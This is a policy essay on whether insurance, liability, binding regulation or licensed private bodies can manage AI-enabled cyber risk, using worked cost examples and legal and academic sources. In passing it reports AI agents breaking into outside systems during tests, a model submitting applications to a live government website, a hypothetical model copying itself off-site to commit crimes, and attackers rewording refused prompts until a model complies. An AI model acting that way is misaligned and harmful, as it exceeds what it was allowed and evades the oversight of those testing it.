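The insurance industry's own researchers claim only that insurance can help manage cyber risk. Pain and Romanosky concede that some cyber risks are uninsurable, and want insurers and governments to jointly develop common security practices, possibly including mandatory standards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy site, says that insurers requiring customers to manage AI risk is "not an alternative to regulation".

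It is less clear whether the US administration holds this view. It has favoured voluntary arrangements, such as its coordination group and the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, and AI Central reports that an executive order seeks to override state AI laws. This shows a preference for fewer binding rules, but not necessarily a belief that insurers or vendors could do a regulator's job. The government has also issued a binding directive on patching through CISA.

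### How an insurer can change a firm's behaviour

Economists have traditionally expected insurance to create moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care to prevent a loss because someone else will pay for it.

Suppose a firm has a 4% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the cost, is $200,000 a year. A security control that costs $60,000 a year would halve the chance of the attack and cut the expected loss by $100,000. An uninsured firm that understands the risk should buy the control, because it comes out $40,000 a year ahead on average.

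Now suppose an insurer covers the whole loss for a flat $200,000 a year. The control prevents as much harm as before, but the savings now go to the insurer while the firm still pays for the control. If the insurer instead takes $100,000 off the premium for customers who install the control, the firm has the same reason to buy it as it had without insurance.

| The firm's position | Yearly cost without the control | Yearly cost with the control | Does it buy? |
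|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured (expected cost) | $200,000 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Insured at a flat premium | $200,000 | $260,000 | No |
| Insured at a risk-based premium | $200,000 | $160,000 | Yes |

The example leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit. Any discount above $60,000 would be enough to persuade the firm to adopt the control, but an insurer that could not tell whether the control worked might offer only $50,000, and the firm would then not adopt it.

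Besides premiums, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe other tools, including the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a flat premium and a $1 million deductible, the control saves the firm only $20,000 a year on average. The deductible would have to exceed $3 million, more than half the loss, before the firm had a reason to spend $60,000 on the control.

An insurer can also make the control a condition of cover. This is cruder than a discount because it leaves no choice to firms that would find the control unusually expensive, but the insurer doesn't have to work out exactly what the control is worth. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice.

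Conditions and discounts both depend on monitoring. Car insurers use devices that record how customers drive, and nuclear insurers inspect power plants. The "continuous visibility" that CrowdStrike promises to QuiltWorks insurers would be a cyber version of this monitoring if the insurers get detailed enough data and act on it.

Some customers would take precautions if they knew which ones were worthwhile, so insurers give advice. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to examine landfills and explain how to avoid costly damage. But advice works only if customers use it, and Pain and Romanosky cite a survey in which nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their cyber policy.

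An insurer can refuse to cover a customer that ignores its advice and conditions. That threat is serious for a firm that needs insurance to win contracts or comply with the law, but other firms can carry on uninsured.

The last tool is refusing to pay claims. Checking every answer on every application would be expensive, so insurers often accept the answers and investigate only when a customer makes a claim. If the customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and deny the claim. The fear of losing coverage encourages customers to answer honestly, and it costs the insurer little. But an insurer could ask deliberately vague questions to give itself an excuse not to pay later, and Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on the courts to punish that.

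Insurers sometimes influence a whole industry as well as individual customers. US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings, and they have lobbied for laws requiring airbags. The airbag campaign is an awkward precedent for replacing regulation, because the insurers were asking for more regulation.

### When insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard

In the example, a well-designed premium only brings the firm back to where it was without insurance, so insurers have to do better than that to reduce harm overall. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) tries to explain when they can. Trout works for AIUC but reports that the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported.

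Trout's model starts from an ideal world in which uninsured, fully informed firms pay for all the harm they cause. These firms already take the right amount of care, so insurance cannot improve on it. He then adds background distortions, the real-world pressures that lead firms to take too little care or, occasionally, too much. Insurance brings moral hazard, which reduces care further, but insurers also monitor customers, price their risk and develop safety measures. The net regulatory effect is the harm that insurers prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds, so it is negative if insurance increases harm overall.

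Insurers can therefore reduce harm overall only where an existing problem keeps firms from taking enough care. The standard case is a judgment-proof firm. Suppose the $5 million in the example is damages owed to other people, but the firm has only $2 million. Without insurance, the firm can lose at most $2 million, so the control saves it only $40,000 a year and isn't worth its $60,000 cost. If the firm held a policy for the full $5 million at a risk-based premium, the control would save it $100,000 a year in premiums, so the firm would buy it.

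However, this firm has no financial reason to buy the policy. Going uninsured costs it $80,000 a year on average, while the policy and the control together cost $160,000. Voluntary purchase is therefore least likely where insurance could add the most safety. Trout concludes that the law has to make firms like this one insure, and he proposes a mandate for frontier AI.

Trout finds other distortions in the AI industry. Developers are racing for market share, and much of the benefit of one developer's safety research goes to its competitors. One careless company could ruin the industry's reputation. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that expects a government bailout has less to fear from a disaster. Insurers might correct some of these distortions by charging developers in advance for rare catastrophes they would otherwise ignore.

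Whether insurers make the effort depends on the market. They give large customers more attention, because inspecting one big company costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of that attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. Clear and strict liability helps too. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help a customer avoid blame, for example by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information hidden, than to help it avoid accidents.

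The model is an awkward fit for cyber attacks. Trout limits his claim to accidents, since an attacker cannot insure against the consequences of a deliberate crime, and he writes that insurers "will never replace the police". An insurer can still make a potential victim more careful, but attackers change their methods, and they may move on to another firm when one improves its defences. Total harm would then fall by less than the insurer would estimate from its own figures.

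QuiltWorks looks mixed by these criteria. Coalition and Resilience specialise in cyber risk, and CrowdStrike's data could make monitoring cheap enough to extend to small customers. But QuiltWorks's insurers compete with one another, and its published material describes no cover for catastrophes that AI developers cause, where Trout sees the most potential. In December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face breach, he gave as one example a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

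### What happened where insurers tried it

The cleanest measurement comes from car insurance. In a US study cited by Trout, Jin and Vasserman examined drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, which alone would have made the scheme look more effective than it was, but those who signed up also became 30% safer once monitored. Other researchers have found strong evidence that ordinary car insurance creates moral hazard, so the monitoring seems to matter more than the insurance.

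Workplace insurance provides evidence on a larger scale. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite studies suggesting that injuries fell when insurers based employers' premiums on past claims, especially at larger firms. But this result depends heavily on the law, because US states require employers to insure and make them pay for injuries regardless of fault.

Trout concludes from the studies he reviews that insurance appears to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, he finds that insurance helps a little at best and sometimes makes the problem worse. This pattern fits his model, but he does not report how large the reductions were.

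Proponents often cite nuclear power. Researchers inferred from insurers' premiums in 1981 that the insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000. A 1992 study of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate. This supports the claim that private firms with money at stake can know more than the state, but it does not show that the insurers made reactors safer.

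The evidence on nuclear safety is more complicated. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident happened at a plant whose operator already had liability insurance. Afterwards the industry set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer that requires its policyholders to belong to the institute. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But US law required operators to carry liability insurance, and federal regulators could revoke a plant's licence. Trout cites the argument that a constant threat of stricter regulation kept the private system working.

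The best cases show that insurers can improve safety. But in workplace and nuclear insurance, they did so when the law required firms to buy insurance, so these cases are a poor guide to what a coalition would achieve if firms were free to ignore it.

### Whether insurers can observe and price the risk

An insurer that cannot tell a careful customer from a careless one has to charge both about the same, as with the flat premium in the example. Pain and Romanosky admit that cyber insurers are often in this position. Most have limited visibility into their customers' systems, and the threats change quickly, so policy terms do not always give firms with weak security a strong incentive to improve.

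In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that AI will be no easier to insure. According to Trout, they expect insurers to base AI companies' premiums on characteristics that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the sector it sells to, because the risk of the technology itself is hard to assess.

Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers have been good at pricing cyber risk in total. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers' claims for the year came to only 32.4% of premiums. He concedes that this is weak evidence that insurers charge each customer the right amount. Individual pricing matters more for regulation by insurance, because a firm responds to its own premium. If an insurer charged every customer $200,000, it could still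 make a good profit, but no customer would have a reason to buy the control.

His better reply is that insurers don't need exact prices. They can refuse to cover a firm without multi-factor authentication, even if they can't calculate what the authentication is worth. A premium based on a company's size also rises as the company grows, which may discourage reckless growth even if it does little to make the company more careful. Both replies seem right to me as far as they go, though a regulator would also write a fixed list of conditions.

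Even an insurer with perfect information would price only the losses it has to pay. Suppose $3 million of the $5 million loss falls on people who have no legal claim against the firm. The insurer then covers only $2 million, so the control saves it $40,000 a year, which is too little to justify a discount that would pay for the control. This is why lawyers, in comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argue that insurance probably will not work without liability. Someone has to decide which harms a firm must pay for, and the firm and its insurer cannot decide that on behalf of the people harmed.

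### Whether competition rewards strict insurers

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect customers to accept strict conditions in return for lower premiums, and in the example they would. A strict insurer that requires the control can charge $100,000, so the firm pays $160,000 in all, including the cost of the control. A lax insurer that prices honestly has to charge $200,000.

But a lax insurer might charge $150,000 and ask no questions. It would lose an average of $50,000 a year per customer, and if customers' losses were independent, it would find out fairly soon. Suppose instead that all its customers run the same software, so that a single attack would hit all of them or none. The insurer would then have about an 82% chance of going five years without a claim. Meanwhile, it would look more efficient than a strict competitor and would probably take that competitor's customers. Trout notes that insurers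 may underprice new risks in this way to gain market share and collect data on losses. Falling cyber premiums in 2026 do not prove that insurers are doing this, but it is hard to impose unpopular conditions in a falling market.

Competition also discourages investment in safety. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a cheaper policy the following year and benefit from the reduced risk. Trout cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland, where monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. The strict insurers in the nuclear industry likewise faced little competition. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the argument of Ben-Shahar and Logue, who count competition among the main reasons insurers can outperform the state.

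A monopoly insurer would have less reason to raise safety standards if liability depends on negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its payouts by keeping normal practice undemanding. It would still want every customer to meet the existing standard. Trout's answer is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took the usual precautions.

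## The view that only binding rules can manage the risk

People who want binding rules can accept that an insurer sometimes makes its customer more careful. Their complaint is that the customer is often not the one who gets hurt. The argument has five premises:

1. Much of the harm from cyber attacks falls on people outside the firm that could have prevented it.
2. Insurers price only the losses that their policies cover.
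3. The firms that most need discipline can stay out of a private scheme.
4. AI developers may be unable to pay for the worst losses they could cause.
5. Private parties cannot compel an outsider to disclose an incident or open a model for testing.

Supporters conclude that only the state can manage the risk, because only the state can compel firms that never agreed to a voluntary framework. Their premises give reason to think that private arrangements leave a lot of harm untouched, but not that a regulator would do better. Most of the replies focus on this gap.

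### A control that mostly protects other people

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil calls externalities the main market failure in AI risk. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit from more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people who had no choice in the matter. Ordinary companies that hold other people's data create the same problem on a smaller scale.

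Suppose a security control would cost a payroll company $150,000 a year and reduce its insured losses by an average of $100,000 a year. The control would also save $200,000 a year for the employees whose bank details the company holds, who are uninsured and have no legal claim against it. The control is worth having for society as a whole because it would prevent $300,000 of harm a year, twice what it costs.

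The company still has no financial reason to buy the control. Its insurer saves $100,000 and can't profitably offer a bigger discount, which leaves the company $50,000 short. If the insurer made the control a condition of cover, the company could save money by switching to an insurer that didn't require it. If the insurer paid for the control itself, the insurer would lose the $50,000.

Nobody in this example is ignorant or careless. Better data from CrowdStrike would only confirm that the control saves the insurer $100,000. A voluntary pledge wouldn't solve the problem either, because every payroll company that kept it would lose $50,000 a year and could avoid that loss by leaving.

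An insurer's interests sometimes conflict directly with those of outsiders. Paying a ransom may cost an insurer less than covering weeks of lost business, but *The Dark Side of Insurance* points out that ransoms help hackers fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks. The next victim will probably be another insurer's customer. The article also warns that insurers might deliberately increase cyber risk, because more hacking means more demand for insurance. That seems much more speculative, since insurers would also have to pay more claims.

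### When liability would fix the problem

If the law makes the payroll company pay for the employees' losses, and its insurance covers those payments, the control saves the insurer $300,000 a year. The insurer can offer a discount large enough to cover the control's cost, and the company buys the control without a regulator ordering it to.

Even partial liability can have this effect. The company was only $50,000 short, so it will buy the control as long as the employees recover more than a quarter of their losses. But they may not recover that much. Someone whose details leaked in several breaches will struggle to prove which one led to the fraud, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. If the employees recover only a fifth, the company is still $10,000 short. And if the law requires only reasonable care and few payroll companies use the control, a court may decide that the company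 did nothing wrong.

Liability also fails when the company cannot pay the full damages. Suppose the employees' losses would come from one rare disaster, and the control lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million loss from 2% to 1%. The control is still worth $200,000 a year to the employees. But if the company has only $3 million to pay damages and no liability insurance, the control cuts its expected damages by $30,000 a year.

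| Legal position | Yearly saving to the company and its insurer | Saving minus the $150,000 cost | Does the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $100,000 | −$50,000 | No |
| Full liability, and able to pay | $300,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Outsiders recover a fifth of their losses | $140,000 | −$10,000 | No |
| Full liability, but only $3 million to pay with | $130,000 | −$20,000 | No |

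An essay in Noema applies the same reasoning to AI developers. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even larger. The essay proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. These could only work in smaller cases that the developer survives, so they depend on such a case occurring as a warning before the disaster.

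A regulator could require the control, which would give the right result in every row of the table. But the regulator would need a rough idea of how much outsiders lose. If the control saved the employees only $40,000 a year, it would prevent $140,000 of harm for $150,000, and the rule would waste $10,000 a year at every company it covered. Neither the company nor its insurer has much reason to measure the employees' losses, so the regulator would have to estimate them itself.

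Liability is also law, so the example is clearer support for legal duties than for a regulator. The law on AI harm is unsettled. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants to try again. In the US, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyber attacks by its agents, and that case may help establish who pays for such harm.

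### Doubts about insurance even with liability

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), challenge the idea that insurers regulate at all. They accept that insurers use conditions and pricing to counter moral hazard, but in their view this only limits the extra loss that insurance itself causes. To count as regulation, insurance would have to reduce risk below the level that would exist without it, and they think insurers face daunting obstacles to doing that. The risk-based premium in the earlier example would not qualify, because the firm bought the $60,000 control even when it was uninsured.

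Trout's net regulatory effect uses the same baseline, so the disagreement is about how often insurers improve on it. Abraham and Schwarcz consider hopes like his over-optimistic, including those behind proposals to mandate insurance against cyber attacks and AI harm. The payroll example partly supports both sides, because it shows that insurance can correct a real failure when there is full liability and full cover, but only after the law has put most of the necessary conditions in place.

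Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why insurers might fail with AI even if developers were liable. One reason is missing data. The law does not require firms to report many AI incidents, and sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved, as when a victim finds malware on its machines but never learns that a model wrote it.

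Insurers would also struggle to assess their customers. Examining an AI system takes experts most insurers don't employ, and brokers and clients press for quick, unintrusive checks. Even a thorough insurer wouldn't know what to demand, since there is little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Finally, so many organisations depend on a few models that one failure could produce more claims than insurers can pay. Insurers therefore hesitate to sell large policies, and some AI companies may ignore the largest risks.

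Under these conditions, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to reduce their customers' liability without reducing the risk itself, for example by requiring a symbolic safeguard that looks good in court. Stricter liability could then create more legal work without improving security.

They don't think this applies to everything. Self-driving car crashes are visible and could be frequent enough for insurers to model. Scanning by frontier models may also make a company's unpatched software easier to assess than it was in 2025, when they wrote, though it doesn't help an insurer estimate how likely an AI developer's agents are to escape a test.

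Schwarcz and Wolff make a narrower case for binding rules than most, but one that is harder to rebut. They concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties in choosing safeguards, so they put mandatory reporting first. A regulator can require companies to report incidents without knowing which safeguards work, and the reports help everyone, including insurers, find out which do.

### Who is asking for binding rules

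OpenAI is a member of QuiltWorks, but its policy chief says voluntary work is not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during development or testing, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. He writes that industry standards should "complement—not replace" mandatory safeguards.

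Lehane would limit the rules to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and doesn't want them to become a policy against open-weight models. When OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August, one expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe may be only part of its intention. A large developer can often absorb the cost of compliance more easily than its rivals. OpenAI's possible commercial interest is a good reason to read its proposals closely, but it doesn't make the argument for them wrong.

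The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill and a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) notes that developers work with AISI voluntarily and that no regulator can test or block a system before release. The committee would require prior approval for some high-risk systems. It also objects that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm.

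The committee's inquiry is only indirect evidence about cyber risk. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and many of the year's incidents came after it finished taking evidence. Its witnesses also disagreed. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the committee that it didn't find the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

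A second parliamentary committee addressed the subject more directly in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. That regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

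The UK government accepts part of the argument for binding rules. Narayan, as minister for AI, told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But the government's reply to the Joint Committee did not commit to an AI Bill or a statutory regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

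In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published expert recommendations that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline standards and be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The experts would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to pass most of these proposals.

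### Rules for developers, software makers and operators

Nearly all these proposals concern AI developers. Such rules could require OpenAI to contain its agents during a test, or to delay a model that finds exploits too easily, but they would not require the payroll company to buy its control.

That would take a rule for operators, the organisations that run software. CISA's patching directive is one, though it covers only federal agencies. Narayan says the UK government is considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services against new threats. An operator rule works whatever model the attacker uses, but its cost falls on organisations that didn't create the danger and may have little money to spare.

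Rules for software makers would deal with flaws before they reach customers who, like those in the ConnectWise campaign, cannot fix the product themselves. Lehane's post proposes no duties for makers of ordinary business software, so a careless supplier could carry on as before even if Congress passed everything he asked for.

### Replies that challenge the premises

Some of the people harmed are connected to the company through their employers. The payroll company's clients are employers who could demand the control in their contracts and pay slightly more for the service. If they cared enough about their staff to add $50,000 between them, the company would buy it. This reply is sensible where the clients are large and well informed, but much weaker for people whose details are held by a data broker they have never heard of.

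The claim that AI developers can't pay is also too broad for cyber risk. A leading developer could probably pay for the damage from an attack on one or several companies. It might be unable to pay for a worldwide outage, and the anonymous developer of ARTEX could presumably pay for very little. The premise is therefore strong for catastrophes and small developers, but weak for the kind of incident that has happened so far at the largest firms.

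Careless firms can stay out of a voluntary scheme. The law could prevent this by making insurance compulsory, as Trout proposes for frontier developers, but the scheme would then no longer be purely voluntary.

The best counterexample on disclosure comes from Anthropic, which revealed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US State Department website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. So developers do sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents without a legal order. But the applications dated from May and August, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they didn't disclose. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure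 process. The practices that US agencies published soon afterwards are still voluntary.

### Replies that accept the premises but doubt the remedy

A regulator needs people who understand the systems it regulates. UK regulators told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that a lack of resources was a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 UK regulators already have some responsibility for AI, and a new law could make their work harder if it added duties without staff. A government can hire experts, as AISI has with its more than 100 technical specialists, but they test models and do not enforce rules. A lack of data is easier to fix than a lack of staff, since a regulator with the power to demand incident reports would soon have more data than any insurer.

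Rules also become outdated. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that an AI Act would take time to draft and implement, while AI systems keep changing after release. They add that one regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge. A law can avoid some of these problems by setting the goal and letting the regulator update details such as the number of days allowed for a patch. But that gives an unelected body a lot of discretion, and a slow regulator would still fall behind.

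Companies can also comply on paper without improving security. The payroll company could spend $150,000 on the required software, never configure it properly, and pass an inspection that checks only the invoice, leaving nobody protected. Insurers that rely on questionnaires have the same weakness, which is a reason to improve inspection under both private and public rules.

Fines may be too small to change what companies do. California's SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, caps fines at $1 million even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. If the payroll company faced a $1 million fine after its rare disaster, the fine would justify spending only an extra $10,000 a year on the control, because the control lowers the annual chance of the disaster by one percentage point. A power to halt an unsafe test or release doesn't depend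 on what a company can pay, which is a good reason to prefer it to fines for the worst risks.

National law also cannot reach everyone who contributes to the risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that US and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's legal reach, and that open-weight models are hard to control after release. Prime Minister Burnham is seeking an international agreement through the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but attackers would not sign it and some governments might not either. This is a serious objection to relying on rules for AI developers, but a much weaker one to rules for operators, because the UK can require a British hospital to patch its systems wherever the attacker lives and whichever model the attacker has downloaded.

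## The view that private bodies should work under public authority

People who take this view accept that private firms often understand the technology better than officials do, but they agree with critics that a firm should not be the only judge of its own safety. They want the state to decide what has to be achieved, or who is qualified to judge it, and private bodies to write the detailed rules and do the checking.

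Private inspectors can work under public authority in at least four ways, and how well an arrangement works depends heavily on who pays the inspector. If the inspected firm pays and can hire a different inspector, the inspector has a reason to be lenient.

### How a technical standard gets legal force

A standards body usually sets up a committee of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned, and revises drafts until most members can accept the text. The resulting standard can be anything from general advice to a precise test.

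The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes two of the more general frameworks. Its Cybersecurity Framework groups security work under six functions, from governing risk to recovering from an attack. Its AI Risk Management Framework has a similar structure and is meant for organisations that build or use AI. Both describe results, such as an up-to-date inventory of systems, and let each organisation decide how to achieve them. Neither sets specific deadlines, such as requiring a hospital to patch a critical flaw within three days.

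ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is easier to audit. It requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with written policies, named people in charge, risk assessments and internal audits. A certification company can check that these exist. But a developer could pass and still release a dangerous model, because the certificate covers how the developer is run.

AIUC-1 is more specific. AIUC, Trout's employer, wrote it for AI agents, and certification involves technical tests of the agent and an auditor's review. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents, so a weak standard could cost it or its insurance partners money, a risk that NIST and ISO don't face. But AIUC needs customers, and a very demanding standard would attract few.

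The EU's harmonised standards have the strongest legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show compliance some other way. The standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules ran late, which was one reason the EU postponed those rules.

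| Standard | Who writes it | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What the state can do if the checker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's two frameworks | A US government agency | Usually the organisation itself | The organisation | Very little, unless another law refers to the framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | A certification company | The organisation that wants the certificate | Little directly, though an accreditation body can suspend the certifier |
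| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside contributors | An outside auditor | The AI company | Nothing specific |
| EU harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The company itself or, for some products, an assessor designated by a member state | The company | Withdraw the designation, or act against the product directly |

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 shows how a state can reward firms for following a standard without requiring it. Suppose the payroll company from the earlier example operates in Ohio and suffers a breach despite having a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. If its clients' employees sue it in tort for careless security, it can defeat the claim by proving that it conformed. The requirements are lighter for small firms, and firms have a year to catch up when a framework changes, which is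 a long time at the pace of change AISI has measured. The law doesn't require an inspection beforehand, so a court may be the first outsider to examine the company's security.

This safe harbour makes the company safer only if conforming requires the $150,000 control, in which case the company still has good reason to buy it. Under full liability, the control saved the company and its insurer $300,000 a year, including $200,000 in compensation to employees. If the company can conform without the control, the safe harbour already protects it from paying that compensation, so the control again saves only $100,000 and the company doesn't buy it.

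### What standards bodies are bad at deciding

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments have handed too much to standards bodies. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated) contrasts two cases. In 1836 the Franklin Institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. People already agreed that explosions should be prevented. In 2021 ISO published a report on bias in AI systems, with statistical measures of bias. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, and Hadfield and Clark think judges, juries and regulators should settle that question because they ultimately answer to the public.

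Setting a standard for patching looks more like setting one for boiler safety than one for AI bias, since almost everyone wants fewer break-ins. But a patching deadline also determines how much a hospital must spend to protect people outside it, and the organisations that would pay have the most influence over the standard's wording. Research cited in *Regulatory Markets* found that industry groups wrote 60 to 65% of the responses to proposals from the body that sets US accounting standards.

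A precise standard isn't necessarily a good one, either. A Chinese standard requires developers to test generative models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. Developers know what they have to do, but Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how the standard affects the systems' quality or cost. A pass mark like this would be weak protection against cyber attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a refused request until the model answers it.

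### Regulators that compete for customers

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators to find ways of meeting them. The core of the design has hardly changed since *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their most detailed example is testing whether frontier models can help with biological weapons, but it adapts easily to cyber attacks.

The government would first state an outcome, such as high confidence that attackers cannot use a model to break into well-defended networks. A group of experts would decide which testing companies could provide that confidence, and the government would license several of them. By a set date, every frontier developer, including developers of open-weight models, would have to hire one. The testing company would design its own tests, charge a fee, and have legal authority to impose requirements on the developer.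 A developer could switch to another licensed company at any time.

Each testing company would have to achieve the outcome set by the government to keep its licence, so the companies are supposed to compete on price and convenience rather than on safety. If one fell short, the government could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The proposal then works only if the government can tell when a testing company has fallen short. With self-driving cars, it could count crashes. But a catastrophic cyber attack may never have happened before, so the government would have to judge the quality of the tests themselves, which requires experts nearly as good as the ones it is supervising. Governments would not have to write the technical rules, but Hadfield and Clark accept that they would still have to build this expertise.

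The market may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark want each field to have enough customers to support several regulators, and perhaps a cap on each regulator's share, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If three testing companies each served two developers, revoking one company's licence would leave both of its customers looking for a new tester, and a government might hesitate to do that just before an important release.

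### Ball's trade of oversight for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) takes Hadfield and Clark's proposal as a main inspiration but makes participation voluntary instead of compulsory. Developers would join because the law offered them something valuable.

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license private oversight bodies. Each body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security and conduct yearly audits of the developers that signed up. Ball says little about who would pay the bodies, but he expects them to compete on cost, so presumably the developers would pay them. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it broke the body's rules or acted recklessly, deceitfully or with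 gross negligence. The commission would audit the bodies periodically and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

The protection would cover OpenAI if a criminal used one of its models to empty people's bank accounts. But Ball would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, so OpenAI would not be protected for its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

He supports the shield because he sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. If someone commits fraud by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. People can misuse general intelligence in so many ways that a developer could face a claim for almost anything, and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Lawsuits are a costly way to compensate victims, who receive only about half of what defendants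 pay in tort cases. Most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient body, and he proposes a safeguard against this. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid bodies with a reputation for leniency.

How well this works depends on how likely a lenient body is to be caught and lose its licence. Suppose the shield is worth $100 million a year to a developer, and choosing a lenient body saves the developer $5 million a year in compliance costs. If the body has a 2% chance each year of losing its licence, and the developer would then go a year without the shield, the expected cost of choosing that body is $2 million a year, which is less than the saving. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $10 million,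 which is more than the saving.

The commission may also be reluctant to revoke a body's licence. If most leading developers had chosen that body, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball wants the commission to reserve revocation for serious misconduct, which is sensible but means that a mildly lenient body would run little risk of losing its licence.

### Objections to the liability shield

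The most direct objection to immunity is that victims would lose their best chance of compensation. Attackers are usually anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. If the developer is immune, people whose accounts were emptied may get nothing, when suing the developer might have got them something. Ball praises the US vaccine injury programme, which pays victims through an administrative scheme and is far cheaper to run than litigation, but his own seven-step outline includes no such scheme.

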